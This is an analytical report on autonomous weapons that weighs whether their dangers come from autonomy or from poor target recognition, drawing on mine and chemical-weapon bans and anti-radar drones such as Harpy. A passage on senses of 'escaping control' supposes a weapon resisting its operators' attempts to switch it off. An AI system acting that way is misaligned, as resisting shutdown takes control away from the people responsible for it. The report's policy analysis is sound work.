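# Unpredictability and loss of control in autonomous weapons: is the problem autonomy or reliability?

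## The argument, the reply and the terms

Once a person has activated it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces already have such weapons. Some air-defence systems shoot down incoming rockets and aircraft autonomously, smaller systems protect tanks in the same way, and some loitering weapons (a cross between a missile and a drone) can search for an enemy radar and attack it on their own. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), cites a survey that found 49 existing systems of this kind.

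Critics argue that autonomous weapons will attack the wrong people, that nobody will be able to stop them, and that states should ban them as they banned chemical and biological weapons. Others answer that the harm comes from machines that recognise targets badly, or from commanders who use machines where they work badly, and that neither fault is unique to autonomous weapons. The dispute bears on decisions governments are now making. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the United States is setting up a military command for autonomous warfare.

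Autonomous weapons have no settled definition, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The definition given above is close to both the ICRC's and the Pentagon's. The Pentagon's, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. So a weapon can be autonomous and still have an off switch, which matters for the critics' argument.

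### The argument

In premises, the critics' argument runs as follows.

1. In war, autonomous weapons meet conditions in which nobody has tested them.
2. In some of those conditions they will attack the wrong targets.
3. Nobody can stop them in time.
4. Nobody should use weapons that they cannot control.
5. Therefore nobody should use autonomous weapons.

Jones (2021) gives a typical statement of the argument in *10 Reasons Why Autonomous Weapons Must be Stopped*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against these weapons. Jones calls them "dangerously unpredictable" because learned software interacts with a changing battlefield in ways too complex to foresee. Jones also quotes a US government commission on AI, which warned of "challenging and untested complexities of interaction" when such systems meet one another.

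The premise about testing has good support elsewhere. Nobody can test every input a complex system might receive, and according to the ICRC, testers cannot even know what share of the possible outputs they have covered. Simulation extends the range of tests, but someone has to check that the simulation is accurate. In war, an enemy will also be trying to fool the sensors. Wallach (2016), in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, a statement to the United Nations talks on these weapons, added that each software fix or new feature can change behaviour that earlier tests had covered, so testing has to start again. Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, concludes that even rigorously tested systems may behave harmfully in real conditions.

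None of this shows how often autonomous weapons hit the wrong target. Some errors are almost certain, as they are with rifles and artillery.

Jones goes further and claims that the weapons are "unpredictable by design", because their makers program them to behave unpredictably to stay ahead of enemy systems. The campaign page *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons* repeats the claim almost word for word. This claim is the weakest part of the case, because a drone that varies its flight path at random is hard for the enemy to predict, but its operators may still know exactly which objects it will attack. Jones gives no example of a weapon whose makers randomised its choice of targets, and it is hard to see why an army would want one.

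The ICRC also makes a better version of the claim when it writes that machine learning may be "unpredictable by design". Here it means that developers of learned software do not write the rules the software follows, so they do not fully know what it has learned. This is a real difficulty, but not every autonomous weapon has it. When the ICRC wrote, existing autonomous weapons generally ran on simple rules that programmers had written.

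Jones supports the premise that nobody can stop the weapons in time mostly by pointing to their speed, citing a RAND wargame in which fast autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The wargame is some evidence that speed leaves people less time to think, but it does not show an operator trying and failing to halt a weapon. Jones also observes that one person could activate a swarm of hundreds of small armed drones. This observation is about mass killing, but it also bears on stopping the drones, since one person could hardly follow hundreds of attacks at once.

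The last premise is moral and legal, and few people would reject it outright. Commanders must direct attacks at military targets and avoid excessive harm to civilians, which the ICRC argues is difficult when they cannot foresee what a weapon will do once activated. Jones adds that it may be unfair to hold an operator responsible for acts that nobody could have foreseen.

It is less clear how wide a ban would follow. In an open letter signed by AI researchers, the Future of Life Institute asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Such a ban would not cover defensive systems or any weapon that people can meaningfully control. The institute also concedes, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, that lethal autonomous weapons would not be indiscriminate in the way chemical weapons are.

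### The reply

The reply can take the same form.

1. Every weapon errs, whoever or whatever chooses its targets.
2. The harm depends on how often it errs and on the decision to field it in a particular setting.
3. Testing shows how often it errs, and restraint keeps it out of settings where it errs too often.
4. Therefore the remedy is testing and restraint, whatever the degree of autonomy.

Someone who gives this reply can accept that autonomous weapons will meet untested conditions and will sometimes attack the wrong targets, but they deny that this sets autonomous weapons apart from other weapons. They treat the ability to stop a weapon as an engineering requirement, so a weapon that needs an off switch should not be fielded without one that works.

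US policy comes close to this view. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive that binds the American armed forces, requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. Designers must "minimize the probability and consequences of failures". A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that its commander intended, and otherwise break off or ask the operator for further input. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off. If the software or the intended setting changes substantially after approval, the weapon needs a new review. (The directive may since have changed. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story, mentions a presidential memorandum of June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy.)

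The directive only partly supports the reply, however. Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, do not need that approval, and neither do supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming weapons. Since the requirement depends partly on the degree of autonomy, the Pentagon evidently thinks that autonomy calls for extra care, even where it does not justify a ban.

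The reply's weak point is its confidence in testing. An error rate from a test range is an estimate for that range, and the critics' objection is that war is different. Defenders of the reply can answer this by narrowing the weapon's use, since a weapon that operates for ten minutes over open sea encounters fewer unexpected situations than one that roams a city for a day. The ICRC agrees that limits on the task, area and time make the consequences easier to foresee, but it doubts that autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war "in all but the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments". The two sides largely agree in principle, but they disagree about how many settings are simple enough and whether armies will keep to them once a war is going badly.

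### Where the person stands

Writers describe three positions for the human operator. A human in the loop approves each attack. A human on the loop supervises while the weapon attacks by itself, and can halt it. When the human is out of the loop, nobody can approve or halt attacks while the weapon operates. A weapon is autonomous in the sense used here only in the last two cases, and the same weapon may have modes for all three.

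Supervision is useful only to the extent that the operator can intervene. According to the ICRC, this requires the operator to know what is going on, have enough time to act, and have some means of acting, such as a radio link or a physical control. Even when all three conditions are met, people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a habit known as automation bias.

The premise that nobody can stop the weapons in time is not true of all autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC, almost all of those that existed in 2019 had a human supervisor who could intervene. But the ICRC adds in the same report that supervised air-defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate them. The premise therefore has to be checked for each weapon, and whether it holds depends more on how much time the operator has and on the radio link than on the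 operator's role as described in the manual.

American doctrine appears to be moving from human approval towards human supervision. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries Bloomberg's reporting from June 2026, revised targeting principles describe current practice as "human in the loop" and envision systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

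### Reliability and predictability

Reliability is how often a system does its task correctly. A reliability figure means little unless it specifies the task, the setting and the user. For example, a system that recognises tanks well in a desert may do badly in a forest. Predictability is how well users can foresee what a system will do in their setting, including where it will fail.

A system can be predictable and still fire at the wrong target. An air-defence system might, for example, be set to fire at any object that moves within a certain range of speeds and along a certain kind of path. Anyone who has read that rule can say what the system will do, but it will fire at a friendly aircraft every time one flies at such a speed on such a path.

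The opposite case is a system that is opaque but dependable. The ICRC compares this to a drop of water landing on top of an unfamiliar mountain. You can say that it will end up in the lake below, but not by what route. An image recogniser built on a neural network (software that learns from examples) can be like this. Its makers may be unable to explain why it classed one vehicle as a tank and another as a lorry, but it may still be right nearly every time in the conditions they tested. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, distinguishes a predictable system, which does what we expect, from an understandable one, which does it for reasons we can follow. Whether dependable results are enough in law remains open. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) examines whether an AI process can count as discriminating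 between targets if nobody can explain its outcome.

A system can also become more reliable and less predictable at the same time. Wallach warned that learning may make a machine more accurate at particular tasks while its overall behaviour gets harder to foresee. Suppose one recogniser misclassifies 10 vehicles in every 1,000, and all ten are fire engines, which it takes for missile launchers. A second misclassifies only 2 in 1,000, but nobody can find a pattern in its mistakes. The second is more reliable, but a commander can bring the first one's errors close to zero by keeping it away from fire engines. No such precaution is available for the second.

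This matters for the reply, which recommends both testing and restraint. Testing can yield an error rate, but restraint also requires knowing where the errors will fall, which a low error rate does not show.

### Three senses of escaping control

When people worry that a weapon will escape control, they may have any of three things in mind.

- The weapon attacks the wrong target. Its operators may still be able to call it off.
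- Nobody can halt the weapon. It may be attacking exactly the targets that its operators chose, and go on doing so after a ceasefire or after civilians have arrived.
- The weapon acts against its operators, for instance by resisting their attempts to switch it off.

Policy documents already distinguish between some of these. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) lists "loss of control of the system" and "unintended engagements" as separate risks. An unintended engagement is an attack on people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack.

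In this report, loss of control means that a weapon no longer behaves as its operator intends and the operator cannot correct it in time. Researchers on general-purpose AI often use the term for something much larger. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reserves it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The report treats ordinary failures to work as intended separately, under reliability.

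The critics' main concern is that weapons may attack the wrong targets and that nobody may be able to stop them. Both can happen without a machine turning on its operators. A missile that follows a few lines of fixed rules can pick the wrong ship when nobody can recall it, even though nothing in its software could count as resistance. The critics' argument would be stronger if weapons did resist shutdown, but dismissing that possibility as far-fetched does not answer them.

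### Four questions for every case

Accidents and attacks from the historical record can test the two positions, provided that the same questions go to each.

1. What failed?
2. Would a person approving each attack have prevented it?
3. Would a better recogniser have prevented it?
4. How much harm could follow before anyone could intervene?

The first question is what failed, because "the weapon malfunctioned" can describe many different problems. The 2012 version of the Pentagon directive listed human error, failures in human-machine interaction, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks among the possible causes of failure, in a passage reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Better target recognition would not fix several of these.

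The questions about prevention should be asked about a trained operator with the same screen, orders and seconds to decide as the real crew, and about a recogniser that could have been built at the time. Ideal versions would not help to settle the dispute, because a supervisor with perfect information and unlimited time would prevent almost any wrongful attack, and a perfect recogniser would prevent every recognition error. The case favours the critics if the operator would have refused the attack and the recogniser would still have got it wrong. It favours the reply if better recognition would have prevented the attack but the operator would have trusted the machine and approved it. Often both would have helped, and then the case favours neither side.

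The amount of harm matters, and an error rate does not measure it. Wallach uses the common measure of risk, the probability of a bad event multiplied by its consequences, and compares an autonomous machine gun with an autonomous system that can launch a ballistic missile. Even if both made the same mistake equally often, the missile system would be far more dangerous.

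## Chemical weapons, biological weapons and mines: bans on weapons that cannot be controlled after release

Critics often say that states should ban autonomous weapons for the same reason they banned chemical and biological weapons. The campaign group Human Rights Watch makes this comparison carefully in *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, a 2016 memorandum prepared with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic for diplomats at the United Nations talks.

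The memorandum argues by analogy with the bans on chemical and biological weapons. Someone who attacks with gas or germs chooses the moment and the first target, but cannot control where the agent goes afterwards or whom it harms. States banned these weapons partly for that reason. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon also gives up control over whom it harms, so the memorandum concludes that states should ban autonomous weapons that operate without "meaningful human control", by which it means control over each attack and not just over the operation as a whole.

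The comparison works only if a lack of control was an important reason for the old bans and people lack control over autonomous weapons in a similar way. Both claims are partly true. Mines, which the memorandum also discusses, are much more like autonomous weapons than chemical or biological weapons are.

### The United Nations texts of 1969

The main evidence about motives comes from a report that fourteen experts wrote for the UN Secretary-General in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention. *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons and the Effects of Their Possible Use* (United Nations, 1969) defines controllability as the ability to predict the extent and nature of the damage. This is closer to predictability, as defined earlier, than to the ability to halt a weapon. An attacker would probably release the agent into the air and rely on the wind to spread it,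 so they could control it only as well as they could forecast the weather.

Human Rights Watch accurately quotes the experts as calling controllability "a most important consideration" in the use of these weapons, but the quotation is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from a list of six ways in which chemical and biological agents differ, which also includes toxicity and speed of action, and even a general planning a gas attack could agree that controllability matters. An earlier passage in the report supports the critics better. In it, the experts wrote that the outstanding characteristic of these weapons was the variability of their effects, "amounting under some circumstances to unpredictability". The same attack might be devastating or negligible, and it might harm the side that launched it.

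The experts thought germs were much harder to control than chemicals. Travellers and migratory birds can carry an infection far from the place of the attack. Chemicals do not spread this way, although a persistent one might seep into groundwater and reach people hundreds of kilometres away.

In a field trial, a ship sailing 16 kilometres off a coast released about 200 kilograms of a harmless powder along a 260-kilometre course. The cloud travelled at least 750 kilometres and covered more than 75,000 square kilometres. Germs would have died off as they travelled, but the experts estimated that a hardy one could still have infected a high proportion of unprotected people across 5,000 to 20,000 square kilometres. The most toxic nerve agent, released in the same way, would have covered only 50 to 150 square kilometres. Unless the weather was extremely favourable, the danger downwind would have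 ended within about a kilometre.

The report's figures from actual wars are less useful here because they do not show how often gas harmed people whom nobody had targeted. The experts cite official reports of about 1.3 million gas casualties in the First World War, including about 100,000 deaths, but this total does not separate the soldiers whom armies targeted from people whom the gas reached by accident. They also mention the mustard gas attacks in Ethiopia in 1935–36, which caused "numerous casualties" among troops and wholly unprotected civilians, but they give no number and do not say whether the attackers meant to hit the civilians.

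The experts had no battlefield evidence on biological weapons, so they relied on experiments and natural epidemics. This helps the critics' case in one respect, because states banned these weapons based on a forecast, without waiting for casualty figures from a war.

Later in 1969 a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a draft resolution, printed in *Question of Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons* (1969). In it, states called chemical and biological warfare "inherently reprehensible" because its effects are "often uncontrollable and unpredictable" and may injure soldiers and civilians without distinction. They declared any use of these weapons in international armed conflict contrary to generally recognised rules of international law. The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 16 December by 80 votes to 3, with 36 abstentions.

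In committee, the votes against had come from Australia, Portugal and the United States. They were probably not defending uncontrollable weapons, since the resolution covered any chemical that an army might use for its direct toxic effects on people, animals or plants, and American forces were then using an anti-riot gas in Vietnam. Humphrey and Meselson report in *Preventing CBW*, a late-1960s chapter on chemical and biological warfare, that Washington maintained this gas was legal. On the same day, the UN General Assembly voted 120 to none, with one abstention, for a companion resolution that called on states to observe the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of gas and germs in war, and asked for urgent talks on a wider ban. States agreed on the need for a ban but not on which chemicals it covered.

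### Other reasons for the bans

Human Rights Watch claimed in a 2016 memorandum that the bans on chemical and biological weapons resulted "in part" from concern about control. When Docherty spoke for the group at the UN talks, she said "in large part" (*Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). The evidence supports the more cautious wording.

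People condemned poison long before anyone wrote about controllability. The experts of 1969 quote Roman jurists who held that war is waged with weapons, not with poison. They note that the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 prohibited poisoned bullets. A poisoned bullet goes wherever an ordinary bullet would go, so a lack of control cannot explain that prohibition. The experts attribute the Geneva Protocol to outrage at the use of gas in the First World War. The United Nations' *Chemical weapons* quotes their statement that chemical and biological weapons are in a class of their own because they act only on living matter.

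The 1969 resolution also gives more than one reason. Before it mentions control, it recalls that the world has always viewed these methods of warfare "with horror", and it cites the risk of escalation as well. The preamble to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, reproduced on the Dutch government's website (Overheid.nl, 1981), groups chemical and biological weapons among "dangerous weapons of mass destruction", a phrase that refers to how many people they can kill. The case that lack of control motivated the ban is weaker still for the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, since the evidence Human Rights Watch offers about why it was adopted is the two UN texts from 1969.

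Some opponents of these weapons doubted that there was any deep moral difference between them and other weapons. Humphrey thought that an attack with gas or germs could hardly be much more unpleasant for the victims than napalm. He wrote that the public and politicians treated such weapons as a separate category, but that this might be illogical and due to "an accident of propaganda and history". He still wanted to keep the distinction because it was a real start on limiting weapons.

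Meselson, who wrote the other half of the chapter, did make uncontrollability central, but by this he meant that nobody could predict how far a chemical or biological war would escalate. He feared that an army trained for a small gas attack would find it easier to launch a larger one, and he saw no obvious stopping place between using tear gas on a battlefield and spreading germs across a continent. He borrowed the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that "no gas" is a simple rule, whereas "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom. His concern is closer to Jones's worry that fast autonomous systems will escalate a conflict than to the worry that a drone will hit the wrong vehicle.

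Schelling's point suggests a difficulty for a ban on autonomous weapons. Everyone can tell whether an army has used gas, but an observer who sees an air-defence missile launched cannot tell whether a person approved the shot. States would also have to decide what to do about the defensive systems their armies already rely on. Humphrey thought that states could renounce chemical and biological weapons soon because no country had yet invested enough in them to feel unsafe without them. Governments that already have autonomous air defences are not in that position. Still, difficulty of inspection is not a decisive objection to a ban. Humphrey also warned that inspectors would struggle to tell a germ-weapons plant from an ordinary vaccine factory, but states banned germ weapons anyway.

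American policy at the time suggests that military usefulness mattered too. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the United States gave up biological weapons altogether but renounced only the first use of chemical ones. States may most readily give up the weapons they can least control, or the ones they do not expect to need. The policy fits both explanations equally well, and they overlap because an army usually has little use for a weapon it cannot control.

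A later ban shows that states will prohibit a weapon even if its users can control it. In 1995 states prohibited laser weapons that cause permanent blindness, before anyone had used them in war. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) presents this ban as a model for autonomous weapons because it dealt with a new technology that also had peaceful uses. But a laser goes where its user points it, and opponents of blinding lasers mainly argued that they were abhorrent, would endanger civilians and would spread to irresponsible users. The ban is a good precedent for acting early, but it does not support the claim that states ban weapons because nobody can control them.

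### Sea mines, torpedoes and landmines

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 forbids laying unanchored sea mines that explode on contact with a ship, unless the mines become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control. Human Rights Watch infers that the drafters considered these mines unacceptably dangerous without human control.

That is a fair inference, but the drafters did not require control at all times. They let a drifting mine stay dangerous for up to an hour with nobody in charge of it. The same article of the convention allows anchored contact mines if they become harmless as soon as they break loose, and forbids torpedoes that do not become harmless after missing their target. An anchored mine also explodes under any ship that touches it, without anyone approving the explosion. The convention restricts how long an uncontrolled weapon stays dangerous and how far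 it can travel, and the Pentagon's limits on time and area work in much the same way. The 1907 convention is therefore a better precedent for limiting autonomous weapons than for banning them.

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 is stricter. It prohibits anti-personnel mines, which it defines as mines designed to explode through "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". It does not prohibit command-detonated mines, which a soldier sets off by remote control. The treaty therefore allows remote detonation of a Claymore, a mine that throws fragments in one direction, but forbids using it with a tripwire. The two uses differ only in whether the soldier or the victim triggers the explosion. Human Rights Watch cites one member state's explanation that, with a command-detonated mine, a soldier "assesses the situation and makes a deliberate decision as to detonation".

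This is the critics' best precedent. States allowed the use of a mine when a person decides on each explosion, and banned the use of the same mine with a tripwire. Few people would call a tripwire intelligent, but a mine with one resembles an autonomous weapon in that a person puts it in place and later events determine whom it kills.

The four questions give a clear result for landmines. Suppose that a farmer steps on a mine years after a war.

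1. Nothing failed, since the mine did what its makers built it to do.
2. A soldier who had to approve the explosion would very probably have seen a farmer and refused.
3. A better recogniser would have helped only if someone could have built one, and a pressure plate cannot tell a farmer from an infantryman.
4. One mine usually harms few people, but a minefield can go on killing for years before anyone clears it.

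By the standard set out earlier, the case favours the critics, because a person would have prevented the death and no recogniser that could fit in a cheap mine at the time would have.

The treaty is a limited precedent because it covers only mines designed to be set off by the presence or contact of a person. It does not ban mines designed for vehicles, which also explode without anyone's approval, so the absence of a human decision was not enough for a ban. The treaty's stated aim is to end the suffering and casualties that anti-personnel mines cause. States seem to have cared about human control largely because civilians were harmed without it, and the argument for banning autonomous weapons on the same basis depends on how often they would harm civilians.

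### Indiscriminate attacks

Beyond the treaties on particular weapons, a general rule prohibits indiscriminate attacks. Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war, treats an attack as indiscriminate in any of these cases:

- the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective;
- the attacker uses a weapon or method that nobody can direct at a specific military objective;
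- the attacker uses a weapon or method whose effects nobody can limit as the protocol requires.

In each case the attack must also be of a kind that strikes soldiers and civilians without distinction. Human Rights Watch points out that the underlying principle, that armies must distinguish between civilians and combatants, binds every warring party, even one that has not joined the protocol.

A highly contagious germ fails the condition about limiting effects almost anywhere. Gas would fail it in a town, but perhaps not in a desert with only soldiers for many kilometres around. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further than Article 51(4), because it prohibits chemical weapons "under any circumstances", including in the desert.

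With an autonomous weapon, the difficulty is usually whether its user can direct it at a specific military objective, rather than the effects of each strike. A drone with a small warhead does roughly the same damage as any other munition with a warhead of that size. A user can probably direct a weapon at a specific military objective if it attacks only large warships and searches a stretch of sea without civilian shipping. The user may be unable to do so with the same kind of software in a city where fighters dress like civilians.

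The critics can appeal to the word "specific" in Article 51(4). An operator who sends a drone to search an area for tanks has chosen a type of object, and may not know which tank the drone will attack or whether the area contains any. If the law requires the operator to have a particular tank in mind, many autonomous weapons are unlawful in every setting. If a type of target in a defined area is enough, their lawfulness depends on the setting and on how well the weapon recognises tanks, which is roughly the reply's claim. Article 51(4) does not specify who or what must make the final selection, so its wording alone does not settle which reading is correct.

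### How closely autonomous weapons resemble gas, germs and mines

Biological weapons are the weakest comparison to autonomous weapons. Germs reproduce, and a few infected people can start an epidemic on another continent. The severity of the harm they cause is also unpredictable. Meselson pointed out that an attack meant to kill might kill hardly anyone, and one meant only to make people ill for a time might kill many. A drone cannot reproduce, and it stops when its fuel or battery runs out. Its users can limit where and how long it searches and what types of object it may attack.

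Gas is somewhat closer to autonomous weapons, because it disperses after a while and harms a smaller area. But someone who releases gas knows where the attack begins and not how far the harm will spread, whereas the user of an autonomous drone knows roughly how large the explosion will be but not exactly what it will hit.

This difference affects the remedy. A person already approves every gas attack, but that approval does little to protect villagers downwind, because the wind may change after the release. Human approval could prevent a drone from attacking a bus if the person has a clear picture, enough time and a working radio link. So states can keep drones and require human control over them, as they did with the Claymore, whereas they had no such option with gas.

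A mine resembles an autonomous weapon in the way that matters most to critics, because its victim is determined only after a person has put it in place. But they differ in two large ways. A landmine can stay dangerous for decades, while most drones can stay in the air for hours at most. A simple mine also reacts to any sufficient weight or movement, but an autonomous weapon compares what its sensors detect with a description of its target. That comparison may be crude or wrong, but engineers can improve it, and users can keep the weapon out of places where it works badly.

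Critics can reasonably reply to the point about fuel that a fault in a drone's software does not need to spread, because it is already in every copy. If an army launches a thousand drones with the same fault, they may all make the same mistake on the same afternoon, and a flight time of thirty minutes would do little to limit the harm. The limits that Hague Convention VIII placed on drifting mines worked better because a mine can explode only once and has to wait for a ship to come to it. Autonomous drones search for targets, so a limit on their time or area restrains them only if it is tight compared with how fast they can find things to attack.

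Critics also answer that limits of this kind still let the machine choose the victim. A drone with ten minutes of fuel can reach fewer people than one with ten hours, but in both cases the software selects the person who dies. Human Rights Watch reports that states with moral concerns about these weapons believe no technical improvement can solve the problem of delegating such a decision to a machine. They may be right, but this is a separate argument, because it would apply equally to a weapon that never attacked the wrong person. The UN texts on chemical and biological weapons offer little support for it, because those texts were written out of concern about harm that the attacker could not predict.

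## Anti-radar weapons: one recognition error under different degrees of autonomy

We can separate the effect of autonomy from the effect of poor recognition in weapons that attack radars, because the same kind of sensor can guide a missile that a pilot fires at a known radar or a drone that spends hours looking for one. We can then hold the recognition error fixed and ask how much more harm it does when the weapon has more autonomy.

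### How the weapons find a radar

An air-defence radar finds aircraft by sending out radio waves and detecting the echoes. An anti-radiation missile follows those waves back to their source. The American HARM (high-speed anti-radiation missile) does this with a fixed antenna and a receiver in its nose that covers a broad range of frequencies, according to *AGM-88 HARM* (2022), a fact sheet from the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. Radar crews can defend themselves by "the simple act of turning the radar off", as Northrop Grumman's page *The Need for SEAD / DEAD* puts it. The company's newer missile, AARGM, counters this by working out the radar's position while the radar is still transmitting. If the radar then shuts down, the missile flies to that position and scans for the target with a small radar of its own, according to the defence publisher Mönch.

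HARM cannot search for long. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, calculate that it flies for about four and a half minutes, based on its range of 90 kilometres and its speed of over 1,200 kilometres an hour. A crew that fires it without a particular radar in mind will probably waste it.

Harpy, a loitering munition made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), can search for hours. Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System* describes a mission in roughly these steps.

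1. At a ground station, the crew program a patrol area as a set of waypoints.
2. A rocket launches the drone from a canister on a truck, and the drone flies to the area and starts searching.
3. When its seeker picks up a suspicious signal, the software compares the signal with a library of hostile radars.
4. If the signal matches, the drone dives almost vertically and explodes just above the antenna.
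5. If the radar goes off the air before impact, the drone can break off and resume its search. If it never finds a radar, it destroys itself over a designated area.

IAI's sales brochure, *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), calls the weapon "fully autonomous and independent". IAI's website says operators can launch it "without prior intelligence on the target's location". Scharre and Horowitz put Harpy's flight time at 2.7 hours or more, about 36 times as long as HARM's. The operator knows what type of target Harpy will attack and roughly where, but not which radar.

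For this reason Scharre and Horowitz class Harpy as autonomous and HARM as semi-autonomous. The distinction has little to do with software, since they point out that a loitering munition's sensor and algorithm may be no more sophisticated than a homing missile's. A person has to choose HARM's target because the missile has no time to find one by itself. An engineer could therefore make a semi-autonomous weapon autonomous by giving it wings and more fuel, without changing its ability to recognise a radar.

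### Scharre's four weapons

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) imagined four anti-radar weapons that could share the same sensor and targeting algorithm. He asked what would happen if the algorithm mistook friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

- HARM can hit a wrong target only if one lies within its field of view during the short time its seeker is active. Each missile makes at most one mistake, and the crew can then stop firing.
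- Harpy also makes at most one mistake, but it searches a wider area for longer, so it is more likely to come across something that it will misidentify. The crew can hold back further launches, though they may be unable to recall the drones already in the air.
- A reusable drone with a person in the loop could search as widely as Harpy. On finding a radar it would send the target data, and perhaps a picture of the surroundings, to an operator. It would launch a missile like HARM only after the operator approved.
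- A reusable drone without a person in the loop could attack one wrong target after another until it ran out of missiles. Scharre suggests that it might stay up for 8 to 24 hours and roam thousands of miles.

The two reusable drones were hypothetical when Scharre wrote, but loitering munitions with a choice of control do exist. IAI advertises its Mini Harpy as both fully autonomous and "MITL", meaning man in the loop. FlightGlobal's *IAI's Harop ups the stakes on SEAD* describes a larger relative of Harpy whose operator can select targets over a satellite link throughout a six-hour flight. These products show that a long search can include human approval, at least while the link works, but not how often operators catch a mistake.

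The launch decision also differs between the two weapons. A HARM crew can consider whether a particular radar is in a town and how close civilians are to it, whereas a Harpy crew can only judge whether attacking radars in the area is acceptable in general. A Harpy cannot return from patrol, so launching one is already a decision to use force. An army could send a reusable drone on patrol during a crisis. If the drone were fully autonomous, it might start the fighting by attacking a genuine enemy radar that its commanders had meant to leave alone, which better radar recognition would not prevent.

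### Damage potential and shared faults

Like Wallach, Scharre considers both how likely a failure is and what it would cause. He uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing weapon can do before someone corrects it or it stops. This depends partly on what he calls inherent hazard. A drone with large bombs is more hazardous than one with a taser, and a weapon that targets people is more dangerous to civilians than one that targets radars. Damage potential also depends on how long it takes someone to intervene, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel.

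Scharre gives no formula, but a simple version of his account would be

D = n × min(m, r × t) × h

where D is the damage potential, n is the number of weapons with the same fault, m is the number of shots each carries, r is how many targets each attacks per hour, t is the number of hours until someone intervenes or the weapon stops, and h is the harm from one wrong strike. The term "min" means that a weapon stops doing damage when it runs out of ammunition or out of time, whichever happens first. If p is the probability that the fault occurs, the average harm is p × D.

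The formula for damage potential, D, does not include the probability of failure, p, so better testing may reduce p without changing D. Scharre can therefore assume that the weapons he considers work properly in most conditions and still conclude that an autonomous weapon is riskier than an equivalent one with a person in the loop.

The number n matters because copies of a weapon usually run the same software, so they can share a fault. People also make mistakes, but Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make the same mistake in the same way. He gives the example of eight American F-22 fighters that suffered total computer failure as they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The fault did not cause a wrongful attack. Testing had missed it, even though the location of the date line was well known.

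### Fifty drones, eight shots each

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an army sends out 50 reusable drones without supervision, and each fires all eight of its missiles. There is a 1% chance that conditions on the day trigger a fault that all the drones share. If that happens, every missile hits a wrong target; otherwise none does.

The average number of wrong strikes per mission is 4, or 1% of 400, but 99 missions out of 100 have none and the other has 400. If each of the 400 shots instead had an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the average would still be 4, but more than 15 wrong strikes would happen less than once in 100,000 missions.

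If engineers reduce the chance of the shared fault from 1% to 0.1%, the average falls to 0.4, but the worst case is still 400.

| Arrangement | Chance of the shared fault | Average wrong strikes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervision | 1% | 4 | 400 |
| No supervision, more reliable software | 0.1% | 0.4 | 400 |
| One person approves each shot in turn and notices the first error | 1% | 0.01 | 1 |
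| A supervisor takes three minutes to halt drones that each fire once a minute | 1% | 1.5 | 150 |
| One missile per drone | 1% | 0.5 | 50 |
| A quarter of the flying time, with few targets in the area | 1% | 1 | 100 |
| Drones go out five at a time, and the army checks the results before sending more | 1% | 0.4 | 40 |

Human approval does best in the table, but this generously assumes that the operator sees the result of each shot before approving another and understands when a strike was wrong. If 50 operators each control one drone and all approve their first shot at once, there may be 50 wrong strikes before anyone can warn the others. If a single operator has a one-in-ten chance of noticing the error after each wrong strike, about ten will happen before the operator stops. If the screen shows only the software's label, "enemy radar", the operator may approve all 400.

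Sometimes a person can prevent even the first error. Scharre retells how an American crew attacked a suspected Serbian radar in April 1999, during the Kosovo war. A crew member steered the weapon remotely, using a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the crew member diverted the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed a church and no identifiable radar. This is good evidence that a person with a picture and control of the weapon can correct a targeting mistake. Someone who approves strikes based on a radio signal alone should not be relied on to do the same.

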